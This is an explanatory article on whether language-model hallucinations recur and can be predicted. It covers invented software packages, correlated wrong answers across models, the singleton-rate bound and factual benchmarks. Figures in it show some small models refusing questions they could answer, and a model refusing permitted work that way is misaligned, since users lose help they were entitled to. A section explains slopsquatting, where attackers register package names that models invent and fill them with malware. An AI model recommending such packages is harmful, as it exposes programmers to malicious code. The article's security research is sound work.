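# Are AI Hallucinations Predictable? Recurring Falsehoods, Their Internal Causes and Their Detection

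## What does it mean for a hallucination to be predictable?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text and then writes new text piece by piece. Much of what it writes about the world is true, but some is false and reads just like the rest. Researchers use the word *hallucination* for a fluent statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. Familiar examples include wrong dates, invented court cases and citations of papers that nobody wrote. If hallucinations followed known patterns, readers and developers could focus their checks where errors are most likely.

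In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, and nobody could have predicted any of the three wrong dates.

The other case is an illustration, not a logged output, from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Given the unfinished sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may continue with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", because Obama's name often appears near Chicago's. The paper calls this an associated hallucination, meaning that a strong learned link to the subject drives the false answer. Anyone who knows Obama's career could guess the mistake before the model makes it.

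### From probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the Obama sentence, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Training, called next-token prediction, rewards the model for giving high probability to the token that came next in the training text, but does not separately score whether that text is true.

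Suppose "Honolulu" gets a probability of 0.6 and "Chicago" 0.3. Under *sampling*, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so about three runs in ten produce "Chicago". A setting called *temperature* changes the odds by dividing the model's raw scores by a number T before they are converted to probabilities. At T = 0.5, the odds of "Honolulu" against "Chicago" rise from 2:1 to 4:1, and at T = 2 they fall to about 1.4:1. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token.

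The decoding method affects whether repeated errors count as evidence. Under greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer to the same prompt even if another answer was almost as probable. A hundred identical wrong birthdays would then show only that the model ranked that date first, perhaps with a probability of 1%. Repetition becomes informative when the answers are sampled, or when the prompt's wording or the model changes.

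### What researchers can see inside

A model turns the prompt into probabilities through a series of processing steps called layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token, the *hidden state*, and each layer adds to it. The running sum is the *residual stream*. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Cheang and colleagues build on a 2023 account by Geva and colleagues of how these steps produce a correct fact. In that account, early layers gather what the model has stored about "Barack Obama", attention in the middle layers carries it to the last word of the prompt, and the upper layers extract a city. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model has stored in its weights, as opposed to what the prompt supplies.

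A *feature* is a direction in the space of hidden states that stands for something recognisable. For example, researchers might label a direction "politician" if it is strong on "Obama" and "Merkel" and absent on "carburettor". Models pack many features into the same numbers, so researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very long list. They then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and these labels can be wrong.

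A *probe* is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. To build one, a researcher collects a model's hidden states on thousands of birthplace questions, marks which answers were false, and fits the weights to separate the two groups. If the probe also works on new questions, the hidden states contain information that correlates with error, though this could be how rare the name is rather than whether the answer is true.

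A *causal intervention* goes further by changing the model's computation. In the running example, we can block attention from "Barack Obama" to the final word and compare the probabilities for cities before and after. If they barely change, the answer depended little on Obama. Cheang and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, open models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier systems of 2026.

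### Three claims under one word

In the simplest, behavioural sense, a hallucination is predictable if the same falsehood recurs across samples, wordings or models. For example, Kalai and colleagues report that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, although the correct answer is 1.

To count as predictable, a falsehood should recur more often than chance would produce. If a model guessed birthdays uniformly, two guesses would agree once in 365 times, but that baseline is too easy to beat because some answers are more common in text than others. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including current frontier systems, for one-word answers in 96 categories (e.g. "Name a tree."). He compared them with a hypothetical sampler that drew from all the answers given, in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary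 text. The sampler would pick the models' most common answer 12% of the time on average, while the models picked it 63% of the time. None of these answers is false, so the figures don't measure hallucination, but a claim that falsehoods recur should be tested against a similar baseline. The claim fails if new samples keep producing new falsehoods, or if falsehoods repeat no more often than word frequency would predict. Three wrong birthdays are too few to test it, because even if one date had a 30% probability, three draws would include it at most once 78% of the time.

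One can also forecast a model's error rate without knowing what any single answer will be. Kalai and colleagues argue that, after its initial training on text, a model should hallucinate on at least the share of arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in the training data, called the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the data occur once, we should expect the model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays.

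If errors were pure chance in this statistical sense, the kind of question would not help predict them, and a model would get the birthdays of presidents wrong as often as those of computer scientists. Equal error rates for common and rare facts would therefore be evidence against the claim. A low error rate in a finished chatbot would not be evidence against it by itself, because the bound applies to the model before later training, and a model can always avoid falsehoods by answering "I don't know".

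The boldest claim, about representation, is that false answers share an internal mechanism. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random false answer a higher score than a random true one. If there were no shared mechanism, a probe fitted on some questions would score about 0.5 on others, no better than guessing, and interfering with the suspected component would change false answers no more than interfering with a random component. A probe that works on birthplaces but fails on birthdays also counts against the claim, since it has probably learned something specific to birthplaces.

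However, a shared route may not help detect errors. If true answers also take it, the errors are regular but still hard to tell from facts, as Cheang and colleagues argue about the Chicago kind. Showing that one claim holds also doesn't show that the others do. For example, we could know to the percentage point how often a model invents dates, even if the date changes with every query and nobody has found the mechanism.

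### Hallucination, confabulation and a quarrel over words

Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations are predictable partly because they use the word differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of these papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

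The rival word, *confabulation*, comes from neurology. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) uses it for statements or actions that unintentionally clash with a patient's history, background, and present and future situation. One patient it describes, a 67-year-old woman with the memory disorder Korsakoff's syndrome, said that her illness had begun with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. Her story was implausible only because of her age. Most confabulations are plausible in this way. Patients present habits, repeated events or well-learned information as one particular episode. Bizarre inventions made up less than 5% of confabulations in the studies the paper reviews.

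So human confabulation has a pattern, and someone who knows the patient's past can often see where the material came from. In that respect it is more like the Obama and Chicago example than the three birthdays example. The parallel is loose because a language model has no personal past.

Philosophers of memory also dispute whether a confabulation has to be false. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that it does not, because the same process can produce something accurate. The point carries over well to models. A model that guesses uniformly among the days of the year will be right about one time in 365, and its correct guesses come from the same process as its wrong ones. This is a reason to count both false and unsupported statements as hallucinations.

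Writers on AI use "confabulation" in several senses. NIST, the US standards institute, uses it most broadly. The generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the term to any erroneous content that a system confidently presents, and gives "hallucination" as the colloquial name. In a narrower and more useful sense, close to the clinical one, a confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap in knowledge.

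In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues narrow the term differently. They define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes the wrong one (KRAS G12D). They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them. This definition suits their detector, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers to the same question vary.

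Kim and colleagues define confabulation in nearly the opposite way, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They paraphrase the question, change the instructions and vary the decoding settings. They call the error a "semantic illusion" if any of these changes produces the correct answer, and a confabulation if none does and no response indicates uncertainty.

| What the model does | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
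|---|---|---|
| Gives a different wrong answer each time, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Gives sometimes the right answer, sometimes a wrong one | Confabulation | Semantic illusion, if the first answer was wrong |
| Gives the same wrong answer under every seed and wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

Neither label is a fixed property of an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this about theirs, since adding test conditions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 450 combinations. Across these, a model that guessed birthdays uniformly at random would have about a 71% chance of giving the right one at least once, and would then be wrongly classed as knowing it. With the ten or so paraphrases that Kim and colleagues recommend for everyday use, under one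 setting, the risk is about 3%.

### Arbitrary answers from a regular distribution

A confabulation can be predictable even though Farquhar and colleagues define it as arbitrary. "Arbitrary" describes the single answer, and the probabilities behind that answer can still be stable.

How often a model will give a particular answer over many samples can be nearly certain even when its next answer is not. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) prompted open models for a random integer between 1 and N and computed the probability of each number directly, without sampling. The method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that spell the number by the probability that the model then stops, and sums the results over all the token sequences that spell that number. Without the stopping probability, the total for "1" would include cases where the model goes on to write "17". For Qwen3-0.6B, a very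 small model, with N = 30 and a temperature of 0.7, the calculation predicted that 15 would make up 57.9% of valid answers. In 5,000 samples, it made up 58.7%.

Further training as an assistant narrows the spread of picks. Ansari could compare 15 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and its assistant version. In all 15, the assistant version was further from an even distribution. When Ansari began the reply of one version of Google's Gemma 3 with "Answer:", the model put practically all its probability on 17, which made even a single pick predictable.

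A model's second choice can also be predictable. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that answered 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a random integer from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, the same model answered 37 in 52% of calls. Parikh found the same pattern across models, with mustard making up 91% of the answers to "Name a condiment" that were not ketchup.

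These prompts are only an analogy for hallucination, because they have no wrong answers and a question about a birthday does. But Ansari's calculation would also work for birthdays, with 366 dates in place of 30 integers. It would show whether 1 January appeared by chance in Kalai's three attempts or is a date that DeepSeek-V3 tends to give whenever it has no better information.

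## Do models invent the same things repeatedly, and do different models agree?

Invented software packages are a better test of repetition than three wrong birthdays, because researchers can collect thousands of false names and look each one up. A package is ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models that write code often recommend installing a package, and sometimes that package doesn't exist.

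### Invented packages

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) gave coding tasks to 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, according to Churilov (2026) in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. About half the tasks came from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Together the models invented 205,474 different package names.

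Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. According to the software-security company Socket, 43% of the invented names reappeared in all ten runs, 39% in none, and the other 18% in only some.

This split means that the models gave some names nearly every time and others only rarely. If every name had the same chance *p* of appearing in a run, it would appear in all ten runs with probability *p*¹⁰ and in none with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. For 43% of names to appear in all ten, *p* would have to be about 0.92, but for 39% to appear in none, it would have to be about 0.09. The wording of each prompt stayed the same across runs, so the test doesn't show that a user who worded the request differently would get the same name.

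Errors on multiple-choice questions can be just as consistent. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) randomly chose nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages they referred to, and asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time.

In April 2026 Churilov gave Spracklen's prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. He later checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages did not exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. The true rates may be higher, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have been trained on them.

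Churilov took only one sample per prompt, so he couldn't measure how often a model repeats itself, but he could compare the models with each other. Together, the five models invented 2,282 different package names, including 104 that every model invented. Those 104 are less than 5% of the names but 42% of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363), so a few common names make up much of what users would see. Most invented names are rare and specific to one model. In Spracklen's data, 81% of the names appeared in only one model's output.

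An earlier version of Churilov's study reported 127 names common to all five models, but 26 of these were not errors, so a name that all five models produce may be correct. Python programmers often import a package under a different name from the one they use to install it, and the models had written these imports correctly.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports a similar test on Rust, a programming language whose packages are called "crates". Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, wrote code for 2,794 tasks. About 22% of the crates they referred to were missing from the researchers' list of real ones. In nearly half of these errors, the model had treated a real module of an existing library, such as `thread` in Rust's standard library, as a separate crate. Of these module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the names in the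 other errors, which include the outright inventions.

Both percentages may be too high. Five of the ten most frequent wrong names were `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`, which are standard Rust names with a stray "t" in front. Six models are unlikely to have added the same letter independently. A fault in the program that extracted names from the code is a better explanation, and it would make the models appear to agree more than they do.

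Zheng and colleagues also report that, after setting module errors aside, 86% of the wrong names were within five character edits of a real crate. This doesn't show that models misremember real names, because a large enough registry will contain a near match for almost any short name. Churilov found a registered package within two edits of 81 of his 104 shared names, but considers this uninformative because there are some five million registered packages. He counts only the 54 names that were one edit away from a registered package.

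### Why repetition helps attackers

A recurring false package name is a security problem because anyone can register it. A short version of the baseline paper, published by the computing association USENIX, describes the attack, which security researchers call *slopsquatting*. The attacker asks a model for code, finds a package in it that doesn't exist, and publishes malicious code under that name. Another user who gets the same suggestion may then install it.

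The attack is more likely to work if models repeat the names they invent. If a model invents the same name in ten runs out of ten, one registration may reach many people who ask similar questions, and if five models invent it, the same registration reaches customers of several companies. Churilov estimates that a search on the scale of his own would cost an attacker about $1,160 in model fees, and registration is free. The risk is less direct in Rust, where a crate mentioned in code isn't downloaded until the programmer also lists it in a separate file.

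Security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly generated instructions to install `huggingface-cli`, a package that didn't exist. To test how many people might follow them, he published a harmless package under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Automated systems that copy new packages probably made some of these downloads, so the figure doesn't show how many people were misled by a model.

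So far, few people seem to have exploited the names Churilov collected. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282, and at least one of those packages contained malware. His list of shared names was accidentally public throughout, but only 1 of its 104 names gained a package, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. With so few names, the comparison could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. More worryingly, the models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

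### Do errors survive rewording?

The package tests repeated the same prompts, whereas Kim, Gal and colleagues reworded theirs. They gave two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, short factual questions with ten paraphrases of each. Of the questions a model first got wrong, it answered 62% correctly at least once when they were reworded. For 36%, every answer was wrong and confident. For the remaining 2%, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once.

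The errors in this 62% were also persistent, rather than mere accidents of phrasing. Gemma answered the median question in this group correctly under only 17% of rewordings, and Llama under 13%, so a user who rephrased the question once would probably still get a false answer.

The 36% are stable errors only in the sense that the model was always wrong. It may have given a different wrong answer each time, so the results don't show how often a particular falsehood recurs. To measure that, the researchers would need to group the wrong answers by meaning and count the largest group.

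Stability also depended on the instructions. When Kim, Gal and colleagues added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of questions with only confident wrong answers fell from 36% to 4%. But a question left that group if a model expressed uncertainty even once, under any condition, so the models may still have answered falsely most of the time.

### Agreement on questions with no answer

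*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models agree on questions that have no true answer. One model was asked to write a multiple-choice question about a concept that doesn't exist, with four options, and to mark one as correct. Another model then had to choose an answer in a fresh session, with the options shuffled. Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families wrote 8,840 such questions on subjects from physics to religion.

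The models chose the marked option for 54% of the questions they answered, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In a second version, the question writer first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about its imaginary concept and then based the question on it. The rate rose to 86%, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

Some of this came from clues in the questions. In the second version, the marked option was the longest of the four more than half the time for most question writers. But length alone couldn't explain the scores. On the standalone questions, choosing the option to which an open model assigned the highest probability was right only about a third of the time. The researchers guessed at 340 questions themselves and did much worse than the models. They did not identify what else the models were using.

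The experiment shows that these models judge similarly which of four candidate answers looks right. We can't conclude from this that they would invent the same details if asked about the imaginary concept without answers to choose from.

### When two models are both wrong

On real questions, researchers can look at cases where two models both answer wrongly. If a question has *k* options and each model picks one of the *k* − 1 wrong ones at random, they will pick the same one with probability 1/(*k* − 1). That is one in three with four options and one in nine with ten.

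*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared this baseline with answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and four-option questions. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions.

| Test | What counts as a match | Expected at random | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
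| Zhou and colleagues, standalone questions | Second model picks the option that the first one marked | 25% | 54% |
| Zhou and colleagues, questions from a hidden paragraph | Same | 25% | 86% |
| Kim, Garg and colleagues, Helm | Two wrong models pick the same wrong option | 33% | 60% |
| Kim, Garg and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same | 13% | 42% |

Uniform guessing is a weak baseline here, as it was for birthdays. If one wrong option on a four-option question attracts 75% of errors and the other two attract 12.5% each, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option with probability 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125², or about 59%. That is almost exactly the Helm figure. Knowing which wrong option attracts the most errors is enough to predict the error, but the Helm figure alone can't show that two models have anything in common beyond a tendency to choose that option.

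More accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong. In the Helm data, the researchers' regression gives 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation above average. This makes it harder to catch one strong model's mistakes by asking another.

Part of the increase may come from flawed questions. Bradley examined 37 models' recorded answers to a harder test, MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong. For six of those questions, the key was mistaken or there was more than one right answer. Bradley considers such questions exceptional. But as models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so flawed questions should make up a growing share of what the test counts as errors.

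### Forecasting which models fail together

In September 2026, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to forecast shared failures from unrelated writing. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared the texts with a compression program. When two texts have phrases and structure in common, the program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs. If *C* is the compressed length, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

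(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / (the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)).

For example, if *x* takes 400 bytes, *y* takes 500 and the two together take 700, the distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on shuffled versions of the texts and removed the part of the distance that character frequencies alone could explain.

They then tested the same models on ten separate benchmarks. Their chance baseline was stricter than 1/(*k* − 1), because they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract errors. Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer failures. The rank correlation was −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks.

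The relationship is consistent but weak. After the controls, the compression measure accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank (the squared correlation). Shared failures exceeded the chance baseline even among the pairs that wrote most differently. However, the measure of shared failures also rises when two models miss the same questions, so hard questions that all models miss could produce some of the excess. The method may help someone choose a more independent second model, but it can't predict which falsehood a model will produce.

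### A search for shared gaps in knowledge

A null result from July 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) started from the idea that a missing piece of knowledge should affect every question that needs it. If some models know little about Portuguese history, for instance, a model that gets one question on it wrong should be more likely to get the others wrong too. Ali recorded which questions each model answered correctly and calculated the correlation between each pair of questions across models. Ali then tested whether the largest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which grow when large groups of questions are correlated, were larger than noise would produce.

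Ali first put the same questions to single models many times. In twelve runs, with 30 to 100 answers per question and a fresh random seed for each answer, Ali detected no structure. This is compatible with the repeated package names, because a model's knowledge stays the same from one run to the next and so can't make two questions come out right in some runs and wrong in others. Ali also dropped any question that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, which removed the errors that recur most reliably.

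Patterns appeared across the answers in a run when they shared a random seed. The software then used the same random numbers for every question, so a draw that favoured the letter "B" on one question favoured it on the others too. Patterns also appeared when all the questions in a run followed the same worked examples. Llama-3-8B, for instance, tended to copy the letters of the examples' answers. A researcher who didn't know about the shared seed or examples could easily have mistaken these patterns for gaps in knowledge.

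Ali then compared 24 models on 500 multiple-choice questions. Apart from differences in overall accuracy, the largest pattern in their results followed the letter of the correct answer. When Ali moved the options to new letters, the pattern moved with the letters. Much of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements of the options. A faint pattern of borderline statistical significance remained, but it depended on a few models, including near-duplicates such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini.

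The test could have missed small gaps. In simulations, the single-model test missed a group of nine linked questions at least three times out of four, and a gap about one person or one town might affect even fewer questions. More importantly, the table records only whether each answer was right or wrong. It doesn't show whether two models that were both wrong gave the same false answer, so Ali's result can't refute the agreement that Kim, Garg and colleagues found.

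Two models that both choose "A" on questions they can't answer will make many of the same errors without sharing any false association. Kim, Garg and colleagues took their answers from existing leaderboards, so letter preferences may have inflated their agreement figures, at least for weak models, and this needs checking. Letter preference is less likely to explain the high agreement between accurate models, since Gemma-2-9B, the most accurate model in Ali's set, did about equally well whichever letter was correct. It can't explain the results of Zhou and colleagues, who shuffled the options, or the invented packages, which involved no options.

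### Shared text or shared training methods?

Models from different companies may give the same false answer because they learned from the same text or because their makers trained them in similar ways. The package names suggest that shared text is the cause. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name, and that every company collects the same public pages. In Rust, 39% of the frequent wrong names that were not misplaced modules clearly came from elsewhere in computing, such as `queryparser` from Python and `winuser` from Windows. A training method alone seems unlikely to supply such specific words.

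The results on imaginary questions are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found that models from before ChatGPT, even one with 20 billion parameters, did not score highly on them. The base version of Mistral 7B did score highly, so the effect doesn't require training as an assistant. Something changed in the initial training between these generations, possibly the method or the text, which by then may have included a lot of chatbot output.

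Comparing companies doesn't separate the effects of shared data and shared methods either, because one company's models usually have both in common. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. Some models may also be more closely related than their makers disclose. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two directly.

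A clean test would involve training models on the same text with different methods, and on different text with the same method. None of these researchers did that. For now, shared text seems the better explanation for which false names recur across different companies' models, and it is compatible with those models often erring on different examples. Training methods may have more to do with how consistently a single model gives the same answer, as Ansari's comparison of base and assistant models suggests.

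## Which subjects and facts draw the most hallucinations?

Language models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but they may invent a birthday for someone who isn't famous. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to how often each fact appears in the training text. Capitals appear often, whereas an ordinary person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. The paper's theory gives a minimum error rate for base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants.

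### Sorting statements and writing them

The theory starts with a sorting task. Take a list in which half the statements are true ones from ordinary text and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Look up the probability that the model would write each statement, and label the statement valid if that probability is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this method mislabels many statements, the model must also write falsehoods:

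error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and the threshold is 1/E. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The sorting can go wrong in two ways. If a false statement lands above the threshold, the model gives it a probability of more than 1/E and will sometimes write it. True statements that land below the threshold can also lead to falsehoods, though less directly. Suppose such truths make up 20% of real text. A calibrated model then gives about 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the true ones can account for at most V/E of the model's total probability, and the rest of the 20%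 must go to falsehoods.

Initial training tends to make δ small. If the statements above the threshold make up 70% of real text but the model gives them only 60% probability, training tends to raise their probabilities because that improves the model's predictions. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because real text usually contains answers. The proof holds for any model architecture, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

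### Facts that appear only once

A model can't work out some facts it has never seen, because no pattern separates the true statements from the false ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call these arbitrary facts and give the example of what a woman named Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. Systematic facts, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, follow a rule that a model can learn without having seen that pair of numbers.

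For arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on the singleton rate *s*. This is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E now counts the wrong answers to a single question, which is 364 for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from all the possible ones and unrelated to the answers to other questions. They also assume that there is only one way to write each answer, that the training data contain no errors, and that people ask about the same subjects as often as the training text mentions them.

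Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays. Two hundred of them concern people who appear only once, and the other 800 are repeated mentions of 80 famous people. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it was a singleton, in which case the remaining 999 statements don't mention that person. So we should expect about one in five new birthday questions to concern someone absent from the training data. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

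The model may have memorised all 200 of the birthdays it saw once. Its errors come from questions about people outside the data, and the birthdays seen once help estimate how many such people there are. If the model guesses these people's birthdays, it will nearly always be wrong. The 20% is a share of questions rather than people, so a celebrity whose birthday comes up often counts many times.

With only 1,000 statements, however, the correction terms exceed the estimate. The table shows the guaranteed minimum for a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) if the singleton rate stays at 20% as the data grow.

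| Birthday statements (N) | Correction for sample size | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 percentage points | None |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the singleton rate. With 100 million statements, a suitable training method would keep the error rate below about 20.1%. *Innovation* (2026) similarly concludes from the 2023 version of the theory that a calibrated model's hallucination rate should roughly equal the share of facts missing from its training data.

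### What the bound leaves out

The bound doesn't predict which false answer a model will give. It treats every date as equally likely for a stranger, so it gives no reason to expect 3 July rather than 15 June. The invented package names, by contrast, recur because they follow patterns, such as the informal names in tutorials. The bound also explains little about errors on famous subjects, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, because the right answer appears many times in the training text.

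More surprisingly, the theory gives no statistical reason for models to invent references, although they are notorious for it. Kalai and Vempala note that even a paper nobody cites usually appears in several places, such as its authors' CVs and publication indexes, so few references should be singletons. They suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else.

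Rarity also doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Letter counting follows a simple rule, but the model receives the word as a few tokens (D/EEP/SEE/K) instead of separate letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. To predict this kind of error, we need to know how the model processes text as well as what it was trained on.

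Tests support the theory's predicted direction more than its exact numbers. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), simulations by Miao and Kearns showed that changing the share of novel facts in the training data changed the hallucination rate as predicted. But in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns also found that the strength of this relationship varied greatly with the model's type, its capacity and the data. When they miscalibrated a model by concentrating its probability on well-learned facts, it hallucinated less. This fits the theory, in which greater miscalibration (δ) lowers the minimum hallucination rate.

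Further training as an assistant also tends to worsen a model's calibration, and common grading methods reward guessing. We have to test finished chatbots to find out how often they hallucinate.

### Rare subjects and the choice to answer

Researchers have suspected for years that rare subjects cause errors. Kalai and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sun and colleagues on the "long tail" of training data, the many subjects that each appear only a few times.

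More recent evidence suggests that models can hallucinate more about obscure subjects than about imaginary ones. *HalluHard* (2026) asked models the same templated questions about real but niche items and about fabricated ones. In both the arts and research, the models struggled with the niche items but were more likely to decline to answer about the fabricated ones. Perhaps a name that a model has seen a few times is familiar enough to prompt an answer, even if the model has stored too little to get it right. "Niche" is only a rough stand-in for rarity in the training text, so this comparison doesn't test the singleton bound.

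Two models with equally low accuracy can also hallucinate at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both small open models, each described 38.8% of the test subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and declined to describe the other 31.2%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and declined only 2.5%.

A cautious model may also refuse questions it could answer. *Know2Guess* (2026) separated questions that models should answer from questions they should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined, and it answered 41% of the others correctly.

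These figures come mostly from small models, but they show why an error rate on rare facts is hard to interpret by itself. The rate depends both on how often the model lacks the answer, which rarity affects, and on how readily it answers when it doesn't know.

### Frontier models without web search

The most recent figures for frontier models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. Its *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 short factual questions covering 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and business. The models answer without web search or other tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

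The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of incorrect answers among responses that were not fully correct. A model that got 90 questions out of 100 right, got 8 wrong and declined 2 would have a hallucination rate of 80%, although only 8% of its responses were false. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, after removing questions that had become too easy. The table combines results from both versions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy figures, scores and hallucination rates, and the rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding. The row for GPT-5.5 uses figures from an earlier 2026 edition of the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

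| Model and setting | Version | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
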